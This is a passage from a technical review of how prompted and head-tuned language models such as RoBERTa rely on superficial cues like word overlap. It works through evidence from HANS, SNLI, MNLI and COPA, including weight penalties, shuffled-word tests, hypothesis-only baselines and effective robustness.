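Accuracy is also a limited measure here because it depends on the model's decision threshold. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS results for a text generator with 530 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning as GPT-3 was. In the zero-shot setting, the model was strongly biased toward one of the two HANS answers. With the same weights, its accuracy was 70.2% with two solved examples in the input, 73% when the solved examples were all entailments, and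 78.6% with more examples and a shifted decision threshold.

Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large may have a similar problem. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for the typical entailment pair and 0.90 for the typical non-entailment pair. It would label both kinds of pair "entailment" and score 50%, although its probabilities still separate the two. The fall from 62.6% to 54.8% could therefore overstate how much knowledge of grammar fine-tuning destroys. Utama and colleagues used accuracy, which depends on the threshold. A measure that doesn't, such as how often an entailment pair gets a higher "yes" probability than a non-entailment pair, would help show whether it does overstate the loss.

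### Balanced samples and larger training sets

Rajaee and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias by balancing the training examples. They sorted MNLI pairs into four bands, from no word overlap to complete overlap, and drew the examples for each label evenly from all four. At K = 512, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS rose from 0.1% to 15.8%, but accuracy on the entailment half fell from 100% to 86.8%. Overall HANS accuracy went from 50.0% to 51.3%, and MNLI accuracy dropped by eight points. After balancing, BERT predicted entailment less often but distinguished the two classes only slightly better. The results also varied a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points on the non-entailment half.

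Overlap errors seem to grow over the first few hundred examples and then become less frequent somewhere between 1,536 training pairs (512 per class) and MNLI's full 392,702. When Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned the base-size models on all of MNLI without a prompt, BERT got 29.3% of the non-entailment half of HANS right and RoBERTa 48.2%, and both got 98.5% of the entailment half right. RoBERTa-base scored 73.3% on HANS overall, compared with 49.9% in Utama and colleagues' experiments with a prompt and 512 examples per class. The two set-ups differ in more than the amount of data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

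Utama and colleagues argue that errors rise at first because a larger sample tends to contain more examples that support the overlap rule. If errors later decline, this explanation must be incomplete, because the supporting examples keep accumulating. Perhaps a model learns the rule first because it is easy, and needs many more examples to learn the exceptions.

The same lopsided pattern appears in newer and larger models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two text generators on 1,000 MNLI pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% on the entailment half of HANS and 39.2% on the non-entailment half, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both models answer in text, so they keep their pretrained output layer, as a prompted masked language model does. They make far fewer overlap errors than RoBERTa-large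 did with a similar number of examples, but still get more than half of the non-entailment pairs wrong. Adding a warning against relying on shared words to the training inputs made little difference in tests without the warning. Accuracy on the non-entailment half rose by 3.1 points for Llama and fell by 1.7 for Qwen.

### Penalising movement away from the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning overwrites something useful, then keeping the weights close to their pretrained values should help. Utama and colleagues started from elastic weight consolidation, a method that makes it costly to change weights that matter for an earlier task. The original method estimates the importance of each weight from the earlier task's data, which here would be the pretraining text. They used a simpler version that needs no such data and treats all weights alike:

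$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\theta_i$ is the current value of a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value, and $\lambda$ is a constant equal to 5,000. Doubling a weight's distance from its pretrained value quadruples its contribution to the penalty, so the penalty is smaller for many small changes than for a few large ones.

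The balance between the two terms shifts during training. At step $t$,

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.01\,(t-t_0))}$$

where $t_0$ is the point 60% of the way through. The penalty dominates early on and the classification loss takes over later. How completely it takes over depends on the number of steps. With batches of eight, ten epochs (passes through the data) take 1,920 steps at K = 512, and $\alpha$ goes from almost 0 to 0.9995. At K = 32 they take only 120 steps, and $\alpha$ goes from 0.33 to 0.62. The penalty is then still substantial when training ends, so it is effectively stronger for small training sets.

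As a simpler alternative, Utama and colleagues froze the token embeddings and the first 6, 12 or 18 of the model's 24 layers, and trained the rest as usual.

| Prompt-based fine-tuning, K = 512 | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
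| First 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| First 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| First 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty improved all three challenge scores by 5 to 8 points and lowered scores on ordinary data by at most 1.6 points. These gains are more than twice as large as the prompt's lead over the head. Freezing 18 layers worked slightly better than the penalty on HANS, but it lowered the MNLI score by nearly eight points and brought the Scramble Test score below chance. Freezing 12 layers helped on PAWS and had almost no effect on the other scores. Letting every weight change a little seems to work better than freezing some and leaving the rest unconstrained.

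The next table shows how the penalty changed median accuracy on each half of HANS, in percentage points.

| Part of HANS | K | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 32 | −15.3 | +41.3 | +13.0 |
| Constituent | 32 | −2.6 | +17.2 | +7.3 |
| Subsequence | 32 | −10.1 | +19.1 | +4.5 |
| Lexical overlap | 512 | −2.7 | +25.6 | +11.4 |
| Constituent | 512 | −3.2 | +17.9 | +7.4 |
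| Subsequence | 512 | −8.7 | +9.8 | +0.6 |

At K = 512, the penalty produced a real improvement on lexical overlap, where the model gained nearly 26 points on the non-entailment half and lost fewer than 3 on the other. On the subsequence pairs, such as "The doctor near the actor danced", the gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the penalty mostly changed which answer the model preferred. At K = 32, the gains on the non-entailment half are mostly larger, but so is the drop on MNLI, at 5.6 points. The penalty is effectively stronger in short training runs, which may be part of the reason.

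These results fit the idea that fine-tuning erases useful knowledge, but a penalised model also learns less from the training data, including less of the overlap rule, and that could explain them too. Utama and colleagues applied the penalty only to prompted models, so the experiment is not evidence that prompting itself helps. The formula doesn't require a prompt, so one could apply the same penalty to the pretrained weights of a head-tuned model, leaving the new head unpenalised, and that model might gain just as much.

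### Templates, training steps and other models

The decline on HANS does not depend on one template. Utama and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with three templates from LM-BFF's automatic search. These templates use odd label words, such as "Fine" for entailment, "Plus" for neutral and "Otherwise" for contradiction in the first.

| Template | MNLI, zero-shot | HANS, zero-shot | MNLI, K = 512 | HANS, K = 512 |
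|---|---|---|---|---|
| premise? [MASK], hypothesis | 51.1 | 62.6 | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| premise. [MASK], you are right, hypothesis | 46.3 | 62.0 | 84.2 | 53.2 |
| premise. [MASK], you're right, hypothesis | 49.9 | 61.3 | 83.9 | 52.7 |
| premise. [MASK]! hypothesis | 44.5 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 56.0 |

HANS accuracy starts near 62% and falls by 6 to 9 points in every case. The automatic templates are not strictly zero-shot, because the search for them used labelled examples. More important for the comparison with heads, fine-tuned HANS scores vary by up to 3.3 points between templates, more than the 2.2-point gap between the handwritten prompt and the head. With "you're right" in the template, the prompt leads the head by 0.1 points on HANS.

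A larger training set also means more training steps if the number of epochs stays the same, so the extra steps might cause the decline. To check this, Utama and colleagues trained with K = 32 examples per class for 10 to 50 epochs and with K = 512 for 1 to 9. In both cases, accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS dropped almost immediately and then changed little. When they trained the K = 32 model for as many steps as one epoch takes at K = 512, it still did better on HANS than the K = 512 model. The number of different examples therefore appears to matter more than the number of steps.

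They also fine-tuned prompted versions of RoBERTa-base, BERT-large and BERT-base. Every model's challenge score dropped from zero-shot to K = 512 on every dataset, although some scores were already low. BERT-base, for example, went from 49.9% to 42.6% on the Scramble Test. On HANS, the three models started between 55% and 58% and ended within 0.1 points of 50%. A classification head that always answered "entailment" would also score 50%, so even the small lead that prompting gave RoBERTa-large may not extend to these models.

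## Accuracy on test items with and without superficial cues

Kavumba and colleagues tested prompted RoBERTa-large for reliance on word overlap and other shortcuts, which they call superficial cues. For each kind of cue, they compared accuracy between test items where the cue helps and items where it does not. They found large gaps in most of the tests and concluded that prompted models exploit cues. Their word-overlap result is strong evidence for this. The other gaps are harder to interpret because the "without cues" items are ones that another model got wrong, and they may simply be more difficult.

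### Two kinds of cue

A model needs the whole input to detect a context cue, such as word overlap, but can detect a contextless cue, such as the word "not", from the hypothesis alone.

Kavumba and colleagues looked for test items with and without superficial cues in natural language inference and in COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a test of everyday causal reasoning. Each COPA item has a premise and two possible answers, and the model must choose the more likely cause or effect. For the premise "The man broke his toe", the possible causes are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

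| Test | Kind of cue | "With cues" | "Without cues" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Context | The entailment half | The non-entailment half |
| MNLI and SNLI | Contextless | Items that most RoBERTa models trained on hypotheses alone got right | All other items |
| COPA | Context | Items that most RoBERTa models got right with the words of each answer shuffled | All other items |
| COPA | Contextless | Items that RoBERTa trained on answers alone got right in all three runs | All other items |

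The phrase "without cues" is misleading. On HANS, word overlap is complete in both halves. In the other tests, items "without cues" are those that a model got wrong. Such an item may contain no cue, contain a cue for the wrong answer, or be difficult for an unrelated reason. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, made the first such split of SNLI and MNLI and warned that the hard items might still contain cues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in entailments and neutral pairs, where it becomes a cue for those labels.

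Kavumba and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 examples per class for MNLI and SNLI, using the usual inference template. For COPA, they used 8 to 100 examples in total, and the model scored the words of the two answers in the blank. They ran every experiment three times and reported averages.

The study included no models with a classification head trained on the same examples, so it can show that prompted models use cues, but not whether they use them more or less than head-tuned models do. On MNLI, a head-tuned model would have scored barely above chance with so few examples anyway.

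### Word overlap after 48 training pairs

The last column of this table is the gap used earlier for HANS, which is how much more often the model answers "entailment" when that is right than when it is wrong.

| Trained on | Part of HANS | Entailment half | Non-entailment half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 99.0% | 9.3% | 8.3 |
| MNLI | Subsequence | 99.6% | 3.9% | 3.5 |
| MNLI | Constituent | 97.4% | 8.9% | 6.3 |
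| MNLI | Average | 98.7% | 7.4% | 6.1 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 87.8% | 57.0% | 44.8 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 90.9% | 20.6% | 11.5 |
| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3% | 17.6% | 12.9 |
| SNLI | Average | 91.3% | 31.7% | 23.0 |

After training on MNLI, the model answered "entailment" for nearly every pair. Difficulty does not explain this, since people did about equally well on both halves of the test set.

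Kavumba and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the SNLI results, although those results look rather different. Overall HANS accuracy was 61.5%, close to the 62.6% that Utama and colleagues measured for the same model and template before any fine-tuning. The model got more than half of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs right. Accuracy on those pairs varied widely across the three runs (standard deviation 17.8 points), so the average is only a rough guide.

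The number of supporting examples does not explain the difference between the two training sets. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. An SNLI sample with 16 entailments would contain about 1.4 pairs that support the overlap rule, compared with about 0.26 in an MNLI sample of the same size. The model trained on SNLI was probably trained on more examples that support the rule, but it followed the rule less.

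Kavumba and colleagues' MNLI model also seems to reach low accuracy on HANS with fewer training examples than Utama and colleagues' results would suggest. Utama and colleagues describe a gradual decline, with an overall accuracy of 54.8% at 512 examples per class, but Kavumba and colleagues' model was already at 53.0% with 16 per class. Both groups used RoBERTa-large, the same template and the same learning rate.

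Scoring may account for some of the disagreement. Utama and colleagues add the probabilities of "maybe" and "no", which favours "non-entailment", and Kavumba and colleagues do not say how they reduced three labels to two. The choice could matter for a model trained on only 48 pairs, whose predictions may well be uncertain. The two groups also took their training settings from different papers and may have trained for different numbers of steps. However, an abrupt decline is not unusual. Rajaee and colleagues' prompted BERT lost most of its accuracy on the non-entailment half between 16 and 32 examples per class. The point at which a model adopts the overlap rule evidently depends on details that these studies did not control. Utama and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues both find that a prompted model can adopt the rule from a small training set.

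### Shuffled words

Kavumba and colleagues suspected that the model's answers depended little on meaning. They first compared its attention weights, which set how much each token's vector draws on the others, for the two premises about the president and the doctor. The weights barely differed in any of the 24 layers. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one example and researchers disagree about how well attention weights explain a model's output. The model also gave the same answer to both pairs, so similar weights are unsurprising.

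They then shuffled the words of every HANS sentence at test time. "The president was advised by the doctor" became "The doctor by the president advised was". They expected the accuracy of a model that relies on meaning to fall to 50%.

| Trained on | Part of HANS | Entailment half, shuffled | Non-entailment half, shuffled | Gap, shuffled | Gap, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Lexical overlap | 92.3% | 6.8% | −0.9 | 8.3 |
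| MNLI | Subsequence | 89.5% | 7.6% | −2.9 | 3.5 |
| MNLI | Constituent | 89.9% | 12.4% | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| SNLI | Lexical overlap | 80.7% | 16.7% | −2.6 | 44.8 |
| SNLI | Subsequence | 85.2% | 18.6% | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| SNLI | Constituent | 75.8% | 25.8% | 1.6 | 12.9 |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the model "barely changes its predictions" when words are shuffled and hardly relies on meaning. That fits the model trained on MNLI, which still answered "entailment" about nine times in ten, but not the model trained on SNLI. Shuffling lowered the SNLI model's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments from 57.0% to 16.7% and eliminated a gap of nearly 45 points, so the model must have been using word order to tell those pairs apart.

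It is also unclear what a good model should do with shuffled text. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) suggest in *UnNatural Language Inference* that a model which treats such sentences as meaningless would always answer "neutral". On HANS, that model would score 0% on the entailment half and 100% on the non-entailment half, rather than 50% on each.

Models trained without prompts can also be indifferent to word order. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large and five other networks in the ordinary way, including older types that are not pretrained masked language models, and found that all six tended to give the same label when the words were shuffled. For 98.7% of MNLI items, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions, although someone guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts. Because all six networks tended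 to keep their labels, the shuffled-word test cannot distinguish prompted models from conventionally trained ones.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

Without contextless cues, a classifier trained on hypotheses alone could score only about 35%, by always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. They also traced many cues to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the data:

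- To write a true hypothesis, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal".
- Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a reason, and tend to be longer.
- Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "no", or say that someone is sleeping.

A pretrained model should pick up more such cues than fastText does. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI together. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa-base on the hypotheses of SNLI, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used BERT. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), whose main model is the small ELECTRA, reports a much lower figure for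 SNLI.

| Source | Hypothesis-only model | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa | 71.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Srikanth and Rudinger | RoBERTa-base | 70% | – | – |
| *Hypothesis-only Biases* | BERT | 72% | – | – |
| *Product-of-Experts Training* | Not specified | 57.7% | – | – |
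| Kavumba and colleagues | RoBERTa | 71.9% | 90.1% | 90.0% |

"Matched" items come from the same genres as the training data, and "mismatched" items come from other genres. Kavumba and colleagues' SNLI figure is close to the other results for BERT and RoBERTa, but their MNLI figures are 28 points higher than Nie and colleagues' for the same kind of model. Kavumba and colleagues take this difference to mean that MNLI contains more cues than previously thought.

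A mistake seems more likely. Nie and colleagues quote 90.2% as RoBERTa's published accuracy on both parts of MNLI when it sees the premise as well. A hypothesis-only model should not be able to match that, least of all on a dataset where other hypothesis-only models do worse than on SNLI. Kavumba and colleagues' MNLI models probably received the premises by accident. The published numbers do not prove this, but they do show that the questionable models produced the split. Prompted accuracy was 69.5% with cues, 38.6% without and 66.7% overall on matched MNLI. If $w$ is the share of items with cues, then

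$$66.7 = 69.5\,w + 38.6\,(1-w)$$

and $w$ is about 0.91. The "without cues" subset is therefore the 9% of MNLI that a RoBERTa model with near-normal accuracy got wrong.

### Selection by another model's errors

If that is right, the 31-point difference on MNLI is weak evidence about cues in the hypothesis. It would mean that a RoBERTa model trained on 48 pairs has trouble with the items that a RoBERTa model trained on all of MNLI gets wrong, as expected whether or not either model uses shortcuts. The mismatched subsets, with accuracies of 72.0% and 41.5%, have the same problem.

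Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of selection with 18 pretrained models. They took the vectors a partly trained model computes for each item, trained many weak classifiers on them, and repeatedly removed the items that these classifiers usually got right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. After filtering with one of the strongest models, nearly all scored between 35% and 45%, and none scored higher. The prompted model's scores of 38.6% and 41.5% are also in this range.

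Stronger filters also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed about the label. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Filtering lowered accuracy most when the tested model had the same pretrained weights as the model used to select items. This problem could also affect Kavumba and colleagues' results, because they used RoBERTa for both selection and testing.

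The SNLI split is more informative, since the models behind it apparently did see only hypotheses. Prompted accuracy was 82.2% on items with cues and 67.1% on the rest, a difference of 15.1 points. Some of the items with cues must be there by luck. Suppose the hypothesis-only model knows the answer for a share $c$ of the items and guesses among three labels for the others:

$$c + \frac{1-c}{3} = 0.719$$

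This gives $c \approx 0.58$, lower than the 71.9% of SNLI that Kavumba and colleagues report as having contextless cues. About a fifth of the "with cues" subset would then be lucky guesses. Excluding them could raise the difference above 15 points. But cues could also account for less than 15 points if the "without cues" items are harder in other ways.

Whatever its size, the difference in accuracy is consistent with the prompted model making substantial use of the premise. The model got two thirds of the "without cues" items right, while a model that made the same predictions as the hypothesis-only models would get almost none of them right.

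Models with heads also show a difference on SNLI. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI and other inference data, and it scored 92.6% on SNLI overall and 84.7% on Gururangan and colleagues' hard subset. These scores imply about 96.5% on the easy subset, a difference of roughly 12 points. That is a little less than the prompted model's 15, but the head-tuned model had far more training data and was close to the ceiling on the easy items. Its error rate was more than four times as high on the hard items as on the easy ones, while the prompted model's was nearly twice as high. These figures therefore don't establish which model depends more on cues, and the two splits also contain different items.

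Srikanth and Rudinger edited SNLI items rather than choosing them by difficulty. They took items that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. In one item, the hypothesis says a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara. Any cue in the hypothesis now points to the wrong label.

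RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with a classification head on all of SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited items right, while a word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa did worst when the label changed from neutral to entailment, at 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a good hypothesis-only score shows that a model could ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks, and its results are less reassuring and vary by task and dataset. Edits of this kind would be a fairer test of Kavumba and colleagues' prompted models than either of their inference splits.

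Deleting the premise only at test time is a poorer test. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), RoBERTa trained on complete MNLI pairs fell to 35.2% accuracy without premises, no better than always choosing the most common label. This could mean that the model had not learned to use cues in the hypothesis alone, or just that it could not handle inputs unlike its training data.

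### COPA with 8 to 100 examples

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) introduced the answer-only split of COPA in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, classing 190 of the 500 test items as easy and 310 as hard. They found that RoBERTa averaged 59.6% on COPA after training on the answers alone. Single words explain some of this accuracy. In 106 of the 500 training items, "a" occurs in only one of the two answers, and that answer is correct in 57.5% of cases.

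To test for context cues, Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words within each answer, so "She was certain she had the flu" became "She had was she the certain flu". RoBERTa still got 78% right. The next table gives the prompted model's accuracy on both splits, with the words in every answer in their normal order.

| Training examples | Context cue | No context cue | Difference | Answer-only cue | No answer-only cue | Difference |
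|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.0% | 55.7% | 27.3 | 79.1% | 77.4% | 1.7 |
| 16 | 81.6% | 57.9% | 23.7 | 77.0% | 77.4% | −0.4 |
| 32 | 82.4% | 53.5% | 28.9 | 77.7% | 76.8% | 0.9 |
| 64 | 84.4% | 53.8% | 30.6 | 80.2% | 78.1% | 2.1 |
| 96 | 87.0% | 57.9% | 29.1 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 87.9% | 54.2% | 33.7 | 84.6% | 80.0% | 4.6 |

The difference for context cues is already 27 points after eight examples. That is far too few to teach a model which events go together, so the difference very likely predates fine-tuning. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*, reached 80% on COPA with RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning. They joined the premise to each answer with "because" or "so", hid parts of the premise, and chose the answer that made the hidden words most probable. The prompted model's overall accuracy after eight examples was 78.1%,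 so those examples may have added very little.

The pretrained model's contribution here is not obviously a shortcut. Shuffling an answer destroys its grammar but keeps its words, and "hammer" and "foot" are still associated with a broken toe. Knowledge of such associations is much of what COPA tests, and Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues themselves remark that associations between words can solve most of it. Pretrained RoBERTa-large also uses more than loose association, since its accuracy fell from 80% to 64.4% when Tamborrino and colleagues swapped "because" and "so".

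Selection is a problem here too. The overall accuracies imply that only about 90 test items lack a context cue. RoBERTa got these items wrong even though it was given every word of both answers, so they may require an understanding of grammar, or just be hard. Kavumba and colleagues do not report zero-shot accuracy on the same subsets, which would show whether the difference exists before fine-tuning.

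Reliance on answer-only cues looks more like something a model learns from labelled examples. The difference in accuracy is negligible up to 32 examples and then grows. Pretraining should not teach a model to prefer answers containing "a", since nothing about English makes them more likely to be correct, and Tamborrino and colleagues' model without fine-tuning scored only 54.6% when given just the answers. The trend is slight, though. At 100 examples the difference is 4.6 points, or about nine of the 190 easy items.

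Kavumba and colleagues find it encouraging that the model does not rely on answer-only cues at typical few-shot sizes. Their SNLI result suggests that this won't hold for every dataset, because after 48 examples there was already a sizeable difference in accuracy between items with and without cues. The cues in SNLI are also much stronger than those in COPA. Hypotheses alone give about 72% accuracy on SNLI, where guessing gives 33%, while answers alone give about 60% on COPA, where guessing gives 50%. A model probably needs fewer examples to learn a stronger cue.

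Experiments on models with classification heads give better evidence that training causes the difference in accuracy between items that can be solved from the answers alone and items that can't. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues created Balanced COPA by writing a second premise for every training item that makes the wrong answer right. For example, one added premise is "The man hid his feet", which makes the hole in his sock the correct cause. Each answer is right once and wrong once, so no word in it predicts the label.

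| Head-tuned model | Training data | Easy items | Hard items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| BERT-large | Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |

The test items are the same in every row, so their difficulty cannot explain why the difference disappears. Balanced COPA has twice as many training items as the original, but when the models trained on only half of Balanced COPA, the differences were 4.0 points for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa, still well below those after ordinary training. The hard items were also not consistently harder for BERT models that had never trained on COPA and instead used their pretrained ability to judge whether one sentence follows another. BERT-base scored 66.2% on the easy items and 66.7% on the hard ones, and BERT-large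 scored 66.9% and 62.1%.

The head-tuned RoBERTa's difference of 6.3 points is larger than the prompted model's 4.6, but the head-tuned model was trained on up to five times as many examples, and the prompted model's difference was still growing at 100 examples. A fair comparison would train both on the same items. Tamborrino and colleagues did this with 400 COPA examples, and their word-prediction method reached 92.4%, five points more than an ordinary head. They reported only overall accuracy, so it is unknown how much of that lead came from the easy items.

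## Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy

A model that is better at a task usually scores higher on every test set for that task, including sets from other sources. If a prompted model beats a head-tuned model on data from other sources, it may simply be the better classifier. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, therefore compared models with the same in-distribution accuracy. Prompting improved average accuracy on data from other sources only when there was little training data. Neither method raised accuracy on HANS much above 62%.

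### Effective robustness

The idea comes from image classification. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example of two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a new one, and the second has 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

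Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models. For models trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the standard test set predicted accuracy on new photographs very well. They used this trend as a baseline and measured how far each model lies above or below it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new one, and $\beta(x)$ is the new-data accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is $x$. The difference $\rho$ is the model's effective robustness. Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy get 70% on the new data, and those with 90% get 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of 5 points, and the second has −4 points.

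A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, because it may lower accuracy on both the original and the new data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in new-data accuracy that a method causes. Relative robustness matters more when choosing a method, while effective robustness is more relevant to whether the method changes how a model solves the task.

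### Interpolating between training sizes

Training two models to exactly the same accuracy is hard, so Liu and colleagues trained each kind of model on subsamples of many sizes and interpolated between the results.

| Training examples | Head, in-distribution | Head, new data | Prompt, in-distribution | Prompt, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 45% | 60% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% | 74% | 57% |
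| 10,000 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |

With 100 examples, the prompted model leads by 8 points on new data, but it is also 10 points better in-distribution. A head-tuned model with 60% in-distribution accuracy would be halfway between the first two rows, so it should score about 50% on new data. The prompted model scores 53%, so only 3 of the 8 points are effective robustness. With 1,000 examples, the prompted model leads by 2 points, but a head-tuned model with 74% in-distribution accuracy would also score 57% on new data, so none of that lead is effective robustness.

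To summarise the two curves in one number, Liu and colleagues take the area between them and divide it by the width of the range of accuracies that both methods reach:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{a_2-a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2}\big(o_{\text{prompt}}(a)-o_{\text{head}}(a)\big)\,da$$

where $o(a)$ is new-data accuracy at in-distribution accuracy $a$. In the example, the shared range runs from 60% to 80%. The gap shrinks from 3 points at 60% to zero at 74% and stays there, so the area is 3 × 14 / 2 = 21, and the average gap is 21 / 20, or about 1 point. Le Scao and Rush's estimate of how many examples a prompt is worth has the same form, with the number of training examples in place of new-data accuracy.

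Two models can reach equal accuracy with different amounts of training data. In the example, the head-tuned model needs several hundred examples to reach 60%, and the prompted model needs 100. If the prompted model does better on new data, the smaller training set could be the reason, rather than the word-prediction layer. When one method learns from fewer examples than the other, no comparison can hold both accuracy and training set size constant.

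### Results for BERT-base

Liu and colleagues used BERT-base with a classification head, with prompt-based fine-tuning, and with a prompt but no training. They also included zero-shot predictions from a version of GPT-3.

| Task | Training data | Test data from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | MNLI | SNLI, MedNLI, HANS |
| Inference | SNLI | MNLI, MedNLI, HANS |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | SST-2, Amazon reviews |
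| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Amazon reviews |

MedNLI is an inference dataset from clinical medicine. Training sizes for MNLI range from tens of examples to roughly 100,000. At each size, Liu and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate, batch size and random seed for the inference tasks, and more for sentiment. They kept the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. This is fairer than using fixed settings, as Utama and colleagues did, which may have suited one method better than the other.

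In the few-shot range, prompting improved both in-distribution accuracy for a given number of examples and average effective robustness. Both advantages shrank steadily as the training set grew and were essentially gone by about 1,000 examples for natural language inference and about 130 for sentiment. Gao and colleagues' accuracy curves for SNLI also met near 1,000 examples.

On one pair of datasets, MNLI and SNLI, prompting did not improve effective robustness. Prompted models trained on a small part of MNLI did better on SNLI than head-tuned models trained on the same number of examples, but no better than head-tuned models with the same MNLI accuracy. Prompting is still worth using with 100 labelled pairs, since it gives a better classifier for both datasets, but these results don't suggest that the prompted model learned to do the task differently.

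The pattern is similar in question answering, where a model has to find the answer in a passage. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other datasets. With few training examples, prompted models had higher effective robustness than models with a new output layer for marking the answer. For the two largest GPT models fine-tuned with prompts, this advantage shrank as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024. Training only a small share of the weights made no noticeable difference to robustness, with or without a prompt. This is weak evidence against the idea that leaving the pretrained weights unchanged is enough to make a model robust. The prompted models were all text generators, such as T5 and GPT-2, so the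 results may not apply to BERT.

### The HANS results

Liu and colleagues plot the HANS results in an appendix, once for models trained on MNLI and once for models trained on SNLI. These plots are the most direct evidence about shortcuts, because HANS is the only one of their test sets designed to break the link between a shortcut and the label. The HANS axis runs from 50% to 62.5% in both plots, while the SNLI axis runs from 40% to 80%. All the plotted models therefore score between 50% on HANS, which a model would get by always answering "entailment", and 62.5%. BERT-base became much better at MNLI as its training set grew, but it did not come close to solving HANS with either method.

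Small differences within this band mean little, because HANS scores depend heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base with a head 100 times on all of MNLI, varying only the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so this variation alone can move the overall score by about 8 points, or two thirds of the range of Liu and colleagues' axis. Choosing the best of 16 runs by MNLI accuracy does not reduce this variation.

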